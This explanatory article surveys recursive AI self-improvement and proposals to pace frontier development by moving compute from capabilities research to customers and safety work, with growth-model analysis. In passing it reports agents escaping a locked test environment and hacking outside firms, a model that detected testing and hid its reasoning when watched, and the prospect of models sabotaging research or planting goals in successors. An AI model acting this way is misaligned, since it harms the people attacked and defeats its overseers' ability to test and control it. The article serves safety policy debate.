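# Slowing AI's recursive self-improvement by redirecting compute

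## Recursive self-improvement, takeoff and the meaning of pacing

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing the next ones. In the strict sense, the term means an AI that designs and builds its successor without humans. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other frontier AI companies already delegate part of their research and engineering to their own models. Some of these companies' leaders and many of their employees fear that this process could speed up too quickly for safety work to keep up. One proposed response is to keep the companies' chips running but move some of them from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research.

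### Good's argument and the degrees of self-improvement

The worry about recursive self-improvement predates today's AI companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

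"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good gives a reason to think such a machine could improve on its own design, but he leaves open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take to find. If the first machine finds a way to become 10% better, its successor 5% and the next one 2%, the gains shrink toward zero and there is no intelligence explosion. Much of the later dispute about RSI concerns those two quantities.

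Good began with a machine already far beyond any human, but people now also use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for much less capable machines. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Dario Amodei, 2026) describes a spectrum. At one end is using AI to make chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters data, which Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, has done for years. At the other end is "full RSI", in which models build their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervening or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Eli Lifland (2026) quotes the full passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

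Most present activity falls in between. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff copied snippets of code from chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Agents, which are models that act over many steps, then began to write and edit whole files. Today agents also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, but people still choose the problems. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified, but remains well behind them in judging which goals to pursue.

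How much AI does without people is a separate question from how fast AI improves. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, distinguishes the two in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He sees real progress in AI that assists researchers and in large models that train smaller ones. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually but doubts that it would accelerate out of control, because AI that did all the research could still face diminishing returns. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name, draws a related distinction in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Recursion is weak, in his terms, when a technology is an input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools were for smiths. It is strong when a technology plans and builds its successor alone. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion, even after METR, a non-profit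 that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Yet he grants that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any so far. A company could therefore move too fast even with people in charge at every step.

### How a frontier model is made, and where the chips go

An AI researcher with an idea, such as a change to the network's structure or the mix of data, first tries it on a small model because a full-size trial would cost too much. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) describes the routine as adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing the outputs. Each test is a small training run that occupies chips until it finishes, so a company with more chips can run larger tests, and more of them at once.

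Companies also need training data. They collect and filter text, and increasingly they have existing models write new material. A model can produce many mathematics problems, for example, and the company keeps those whose answers prove correct. Developers also build simulated environments in which a model tries things and collects points. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) likens these to videogames for AI. Generating data in this way is inference, which means running a trained model, and it also takes chips.

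Training itself has two parts. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in the simulated environments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The model must run to make these attempts, so a good part of this training is also inference. Staff test the model's abilities, including dangerous ones, and its behaviour both throughout the process and after training, and use the results to plan the next experiments.

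AI agents now work at all of these stages, and they need chips to run. Ball points out that Anthropic's software engineering, experiment design, data generation and analysis run on inference compute, which every frontier company has expanded enormously. Agents now use chip-hours to do work that employees once did, and some of that work saves chip-hours. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading these as real-world training gains, since much depends on how poor the starting code is. Still, the test shows on a small scale how agents can use compute to find improvements that let the same chips do more research.

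AI companies serve customers from the same stock of compute they use for research. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the company runs the model on hardware, most of which could have run an experiment or a research agent instead.

### Fast and gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them. It is fast if it takes months or less and gradual if it takes years.

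Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast Good's argument as a question about returns on reinvestment, since a mind that becomes smarter can use its new intelligence to become smarter still. In the simplest version, each unit of improvement lets the system find *k* more units, so the total after many rounds is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. This total approaches 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1 and grows without limit if *k* is 1 or more. Yudkowsky expected high returns, partly because humans evolved the ability to do science without brains vastly larger than those of their ape-like ancestors. He thought one project might go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours, with little sign of it in the economy beforehand.

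Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, agreed that growth would eventually become explosive but disagreed about what would come first. He argued that people use weaker AI as soon as it is profitable, so systems slightly worse than the explosive kind should already have changed the world by the time the explosive kind arrives. In 2018 he made this view testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He later restated the view in terms of revenue, expecting general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive.

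Even a "gradual" takeoff would be fast by today's standards. At recent growth rates, world output takes more than twenty years to double, so doubling in four years would already be an upheaval. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff may still expect AI to far surpass human researchers within a few years.

The current fast-takeoff scenario takes less than a year. In Transformer's account, AI first automates coding and AI research. Within months it generates the data and environments for its successors and finds a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's, which lets it learn other fields from little human data. The doubtful step is from code to everything else, because a program can often check code or a proof easily, but no such check exists for most real-world work. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he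 adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

### Why speed itself is the worry

Cyberattacks, engineered viruses and models that escape control are dangers with or without RSI, but RSI leaves less time to deal with them. Claude Mythos brought a marked jump in hacking ability, and Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, say they cannot rule out jumps of that size every week or even every day. Defenders already struggle to deal with one such jump. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of a project to secure widely used software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck moved from finding them to patching them.

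Testing also takes time, because a stronger model can defeat a test that worked on a weaker one. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that OpenAI's model Astra detected around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Evaluators who find this out have to devise new methods. They work faster than legislatures and courts, but a fast-moving company may still be several models further on by the time they finish.

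One reply is that AI speeds up safety research too, and this has some merit. Anthropic gave agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and discovering such problems takes time. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball goes further and thinks the path to safe AI might be impossible without AI as a tool. This is a good objection to switching the chips off, but a much weaker one to giving more of them to safety research.

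The faster AI research moves, the further a company falls behind by pausing. Rodriguez argues that if a company pauses for a month today, its rivals gain about a month on it. A rival that has fully automated its research may gain several months.

### How "pacing" entered public debate

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI's capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. It is milder than a pause, which people have called for since at least 2023. The word reached a wide public on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Beatrice Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test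 environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The signatories wrote that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, attributes the number of signatures to that restraint. By a rough count he quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

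In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (New York State Assembly, 2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing targets that nobody had set them. Amodei feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for people to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.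 *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day.

It is less clear what they agreed on, because "pacing" covers very different amounts of slowing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and in November he committed Anthropic to a trial in which it keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly small and wants the race stopped. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. The Institute for Progress ties pacing to resources and says companies should have incentives to move compute and talent into serving users or into safety if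 automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk.

### The argument in four premises

The case for pacing AI by moving compute rests on four claims.

1. The loop is dangerous if it is fast. One can accept this and still think, with Naam, that the loop will stay too weak for the danger to arise.

2. The loop runs on compute. Experiments, training and research agents all occupy chips, and Anthropic expects that under full RSI the availability of compute would set the pace, or else the speed at which AI finds more efficient algorithms. That alternative matters a great deal. If AI can keep finding better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, moving chips away buys little time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model progress in algorithms as itself a product of investment in compute. Their model thereby rules out an explosion driven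 by software alone, so it cannot serve as evidence against one.

3. Compute can be moved. The chips suit other work, and customers pay for some of it. The company still gives up research speed, and perhaps its lead, if its rivals carry on as before.

4. The move can be checked. Anthropic says that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Research agents may be harder still to spot, since a chip that runs one does much the same arithmetic as a chip that answers a customer.

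## The proposals to move compute away from capabilities research

The most detailed plan is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. It proposes that AI companies first publish how they use their chips, with an outside auditor checking the figures. From January 2027, the companies would move compute out of capabilities research until that research used no more than a fixed share of their compute, 15% in the headline case. The Institute for Progress prefers to define in advance what counts as dangerous and move compute only if a company reaches that point. Other proposals would leave compute where it is and restrict which models may do research, or how much risk a company may take.

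### A disclosure, then a cap

To produce the figures it publishes, Larsen and Dean would have a company log every job on its chips, including who started the job, how many chip-hours it took and which data it used. If an agent launched the job, the log would identify that agent. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Because an hour on an old chip provides less computation than an hour on a new one, the company would convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip.

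On the website they built for the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a new disclosure every two weeks. Each would include an estimate of its error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. The company would pick these projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If mislabelled work used a tenth of the compute classed as non-capabilities, a sample of 30 would include some of it about 96% of the time.

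The authors illustrate the move with an example company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle (spares, downtime, new racks) | 7% | 7% |

The missing 2% and 1% are compute used to generate answers for customers, which the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean count this compute as part of capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66% before and 20% after.

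The effect of these proposals depends on what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean include any job that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a fuller definition. They note that the simplest rule would class everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Nobody could evade that rule, but a cap would then also restrict safety research and customers' access to models. Westover and Sheffield value this access because it spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt some narrow kinds of safety and product work. In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless job as capabilities work than exempt a capabilities job.

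No law would back the cap at first. Dean and Larsen would put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, then move them as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports. The California framework looks like a weak place to start. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. Dean and Larsen hope that a company able to prove it is pacing would pressure its rivals to do the same, and that lawmakers could later adopt a system companies had already tested.

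Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they say is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. Governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable. One candidate is the group's "Plan A". Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it as a joint pause in frontier development by the US and China for a couple of years. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

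Because the cap is a percentage, it allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute to less than a quarter of its previous level, but if the company's total stock of chips doubled every year, research compute would return to its old level in a little over two years. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead combines a hard cap on each company's total research compute, a tax that rises as the company uses more of its allowance, and a separate limit on any single training run. The hard cap addresses dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as misaligned AI, while the tax addresses harms that grow more smoothly and that society needs time to adapt to. The limit on training runs is a backstop against evasion.

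### The August version: floors instead of a cap

The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, about a week after the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The proposal would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes or for donations of compute to safety non-profits, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The federal government would enforce these minimums through auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

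A company could evade the customer floor by selling compute to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and hand the data over. The proposal would therefore bar frontier companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

A harder problem for the safety floor is that a lot of research improves both safety and capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also makes it a better product. The authors expect a regulator to find it very difficult to tell the two kinds of research apart, partly because the company knows far more about its own work. So they would require the company to publish the code and the results. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay for all of that compute but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would do better to keep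 its capabilities research within the 5%.

This is a sensible deterrent, but it works by changing the company's motives, and some safety research will improve capabilities whatever the company intends. Publication then gives these improvements to every rival, including Chinese ones. In their modelling, the authors assume that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Publication could also make the safety research worse, because a company that has to publish its code may keep its best methods out of the experiments and so learn less about the models it actually builds.

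The proposal is to begin with a safety floor of about 5%, which is meant to be low enough to do no harm even if companies misused all of it. Researchers could withhold some code, such as anything that would reveal a model's architecture, and could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The floor would rise towards 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capabilities progress.

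The November plan drops the August plan's requirement to publish code. It instead distinguishes capabilities research from other research, and counts mixed research as capabilities research. This protects companies' secrets, but someone has to classify each large job. The November cap is also looser, at 15% compared with the 5% left over in the August plan.

The group's position on timing also changed. In August its members were confident about aggressive pacing only from roughly the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI. Their median forecasts for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting immediately was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good. An early start mostly delays the Automated Coder and does less to lengthen the takeoff that follows. But a government that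 plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after companies have passed more dangerous ones. All the members supported an immediate trial of moderate pacing. By 10 November, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wrote that companies should begin pacing as soon as possible.

### Thresholds first

In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly, so their proposal is conditional. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move staff and compute out of that research.

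The resources could go towards spreading existing AI through the economy, by serving more users or developing applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They could also go towards making further automation safer, through research on the models themselves or defences that help society withstand them. Even a company that had crossed a threshold might still improve its models much faster than companies do today, but the institute wants to avoid a jump like that of Claude Mythos every day.

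A conditional rule is easier for people who disagree about RSI to accept. Someone who, like Naam, expects the loop to stay weak can agree to a threshold because they believe no company will reach it. It is harder to set the threshold and to tell when a company has crossed it. The institute leaves the numbers to later analysis and would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, write guidelines, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. But measures of acceleration already conflict. The institute notes that Anthropic's benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in its own data as of August 2026. Regulators applying the same threshold that month could have disagreed about whether a company had crossed it, depending on which measure they used.

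For now, the institute supports only measures that would impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never materialise. A 15% cap from January 2027 would not qualify, because companies would give up most of their research compute whether or not the danger was real. Disclosure would probably qualify. The institute's first recommendation is that frontier companies publish information about how far they have automated their research, which is close to the first step Larsen and Dean want.

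### Why move the chips instead of switching them off

All of these proposals would keep the data centres running, mainly because a company that switched its chips off would still have to pay for them. Under the August floors, the company could instead sell the output of at least 70% of its chips, if it found customers. The Institute for Progress also has a political reason. It fears that if serious risks appear and nobody has prepared a better response, politicians will turn to something like the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also take away computing power that people could use for other problems.

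Safety research also needs compute. Some experiments are large, and monitoring, in which one model checks another's work, takes more compute as a company runs more agents. In Larsen and Dean's example, safety research and monitoring for misuse each get nearly three times as much compute as before. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give safety research a fifth of the compute it then had.

A company can also move compute gradually. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. Leicht contrasts this with pacing, which means choosing a speed and changing it as circumstances change. The AI Futures Project would adjust its floors according to measured capabilities, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Auditors would need to run their own tests on internal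 models, since a company could train a model to do badly on the index. Leicht warns, though, that people have not yet agreed on what pacing would involve in practice, and that every proposed mechanism has flaws.

The serious drawback of keeping the chips running is that a company can turn them back to research at any time. The AI Futures Project recognises that if compute accumulates for years outside capabilities research under an international agreement, and the agreement then collapses, companies could use all of it at once and bring about a very fast takeoff. *AI 2040*, the group's longer plan, therefore includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The group thinks this danger matters less for a domestic slowdown, which could last only a year or so before China caught up.

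Algorithms can accumulate in the same way. Lifland argues that if companies only delay their training runs, their researchers will keep finding better methods, and capabilities will jump when training resumes. Someone could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. A cap on all research compute slows both training and the search for methods, which is a good reason to prefer it to a delay in training alone.

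### Pauses and limits on which models do research

The August post also includes a full pause, expressed as a customer floor of 100%, under which any chip not serving customers would sit idle. Auditors could check this more easily than a split because they would not have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, but safety research would stop too. A company could also generate training data in advance and use it when the pause ended, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The post presents the pause as a stopgap until the government can manage one of the finer controls.

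Other proposals would last far longer. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday explain a plan, which they support with more than twenty colleagues, to stop training new frontier models for about ten years. Manufacturers would switch to chips that run existing models well but cannot train new ones efficiently, so companies could not easily turn the new chips back to research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

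A rule about the age of models would weaken the AI that does the research without reducing the compute available for it. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster models improve, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind the newest one, so the rule would slow research most in the fast takeoff that people fear and very little if progress is slow. Sceptics of RSI can therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. The public would probably also get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. A model capable of sabotaging AI research, or of shaping its successor to share its own aims, would have to wait longer for an opportunity to do so.

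Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's post raised two problems with the nine-month rule. Capabilities could build up without feedback on how the newest models behave in real work, and it is hard to say when training ends because companies keep adjusting their models. Accounting for compute would also remain difficult under the rule. Lifland points out that a company could run a forbidden model on chips that the auditors do not know about, or have a publicly available model do the research and bring the results inside.

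Amodei wants a milder rule of the same kind. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Even 90 days is only a third of nine months, and Anthropic is trying out a wait of just 14 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work, so it can make the exemption as wide as it likes. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed a given level of capability without matching gains in safety. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an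 AI could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

These waits have the opposite effect from a delay in selling a model, which gives the company the model before its customers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count a delay in public release as pacing, because the company can keep building while its customers wait.

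Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made a simpler suggestion, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard says that "by definition" the frontier would then not advance, and that power would be less concentrated. The second point is good, but the first is wrong, because a company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The new leader would then have to stop using its own model for frontier research, and a third company could overtake it. The suggestion would keep the companies close together, but it might not slow them much. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but he argues that a company that says it wants one, and has the best model, should start with itself.

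### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project regards all of these limits as stand-ins for a limit on the chance of catastrophe, which it would ideally set by law. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate how likely a company was to cause a catastrophe over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to stay below a set level, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

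The paper shows how such a number might be derived. Suppose that at full speed AI would take a year and a half to go from the Automated Coder to dominating top human experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Suppose also that good regulation could cut this risk to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this gives a ceiling of roughly 1% per company per month. The figure is loose, because three companies at 1% a month would together reach 40% in about seventeen months, which is no longer than the takeoff at full speed. If regulation stretched the takeoff to two and a half years, the ceiling would have to be nearer 0.6%.

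Either figure is enormous by the standards of other industries. The paper notes that US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But it says AI companies probably couldn't easily keep the risk below even 1%, because so much would change so quickly.

They still prefer a ceiling to a fixed compute share if assessors can do the job well. A fixed share gains most of its extra time while AI is relatively weak, but that time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. A ceiling also rewards companies for reducing risk in ways other than slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals would lower its risk by withdrawing the model, but a fixed compute share would give it no particular reason to do so.

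This rule is better in theory but much easier to corrupt. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could punish a company it disliked by finding assessors who would give high ones. Nobody could prove that a judgement about an unprecedented event was biased. A count of chip-hours is cruder, but a company and its critics can at least argue about the same number, and the same share applies to every company.

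### Could the US government order it?

In August, the AI Futures Project claimed that the US government could require companies to pace "today with essentially no further preparation". It gave little legal argument for this, but mentioned the Defense Production Act as a way to control the supply of compute. It also conceded that some of its proposals may need congressional approval, and that a new agency with the power to compel audits might need its own act of Congress.

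One reader replied under the post that no law lets anyone do this. Agencies have only the powers that Congress has given them, and no statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The government would probably have to stretch one of two older laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six to three that the first does not authorise tariffs, and the reader expects judges to be just as wary of other novel uses. The second lets the president allocate materials, but the reader argues that Congress designed that power to make factories produce more, and that courts would balk at using it to make data centres produce less. This objection is stronger against a shutdown than against a customer floor, because under a floor the data centres would keep producing, but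 for different people. Still, nobody has used the power to slow a technology, and a court could easily reject that distinction as too fine.

The reader also objects that regulation would take too long. The reader estimates that an agency needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule, which a single judge can then suspend, and that the whole process would take four to six years if it required a new statute first. The group itself forecasts that the Automated Coder will arrive before then. Other readers answered that Congress passed emergency bills within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the pandemic, and that the executive branch has already pushed Anthropic and OpenAI around without clear legal authority. The emergency bills suggest that four to six years is too long an estimate if a disaster frightens Congress. The treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI shows only that a government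 can act without authority, which was the first reader's complaint.

It is unclear whether Congress will help. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers the prospects for an AI bill after the November 2026 elections. He thinks it could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. But President Trump opposes pacing and can veto the bill, and an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects those votes to be hard to get at today's level of concern without weakening the bill.

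Companies could start the November plan by publishing their figures voluntarily, but they could also stop at any time. Another reader observed that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, the nearest existing model for such audits, is also voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings were harmless, then restrict access once an audit threatened its training. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced. Until auditors of AI companies have the same right, a company can shut them out the day it abandons its cap.

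## Growth theory: how research speed depends on compute

A cap on capabilities research gains time only if the research slows down when it has fewer chips. Economists have studied a similar question for decades: how much faster technology advances when an industry spends more on research. Several have now adapted their models to AI.

### What goes into research

The models build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that A doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute. The speed at which A rises depends on research effort, F, and on how far A has already risen:

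dA/dt = A^φ × F^λ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect future ones. If φ is below 1, a team of constant size makes smaller and smaller percentage gains, because it has already found the easy improvements. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for people duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort gives only about 1.4 times the progress.

AI research needs someone to think up and interpret experiments, and chips to run them on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

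F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute used for experiments, L is cognitive labour, γ (gamma) is the weight on compute and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so researchers can make up for much of a chip shortage by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra researchers are soon left waiting for chips because they eventually have to test each idea at scale. When σ is exactly 1, the function simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

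The value of σ makes an enormous difference. Take an imaginary company that starts with one unit of each input, gives them equal weight and produces one unit of research effort:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a quarter of the experiment compute | Effort with a quarter of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 35 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
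| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Now suppose an AI can do everything a human researcher does. If the company has H human researchers, uses an amount I of inference compute for research, and needs n units of compute to run one AI researcher with the original algorithms, its total labour is

L = H + (A × I)/n

The formula includes A because more efficient algorithms let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers then raise A further, which is the feedback loop. When people do all the research, taking chips away reduces only one of the two inputs, compute. When the company relies on AI researchers, it also reduces the other input, labour, because AI researchers run on chips too. The last column of the table shows that research effort then falls to a quarter, whatever the value of σ.

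### When the loop accelerates

Suppose AI does practically all the thinking. The model then reduces to

dA/dt = cA^(1+k)

Here c contains everything that sets the pace at a given level of technology, including the amount of compute, and k measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. (This k differs from the one in Yudkowsky's series, whose threshold was 1. Here the threshold is zero.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^k. If k is negative, growth slows as A rises. If k is zero, growth is steadily exponential. If k is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Collecting the A terms on one side and integrating from the starting level, A0, gives

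1/A0^k − 1/A^k = kct

As A grows without limit, the second term vanishes, and the time of the explosion is

T = 1/(k c A0^k)

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the simple model can apply until T at the latest. For this reason, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also model how far software is from its limits.

If the company cuts all its research compute, including what its agents use, to a fraction m of the old level, its research effort is multiplied by m and c by m^λ. T rises in inverse proportion to c. For example, with c at 0.5 a year, k at 0.5 and A0 at 1, the explosion comes after four years, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. Halving c delays the explosion to eight years but leaves that percentage unchanged.

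The cut does not change k, because k does not depend on the number of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, k is φ + λ − 1 if compute and labour are substitutes, φ + (1 − γ)λ − 1 if σ is exactly 1, and φ − 1 if they are complements. Moving compute therefore delays an explosion in this model but does not prevent one. The delay is proportional to the time left. A cut that halves research speed adds two years if the explosion was two years away, and two months if it was two months away.

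*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's simplest model, higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether the number is above 1. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, so policies that wait for visible acceleration could act too late.

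Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, concludes that pacing would achieve little if an explosion is possible. He estimates that halving the speed of progress might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. The formula gives roughly the same delays. Whether the extra years are worthwhile depends on what people would do with them, which we can't learn from a growth model.

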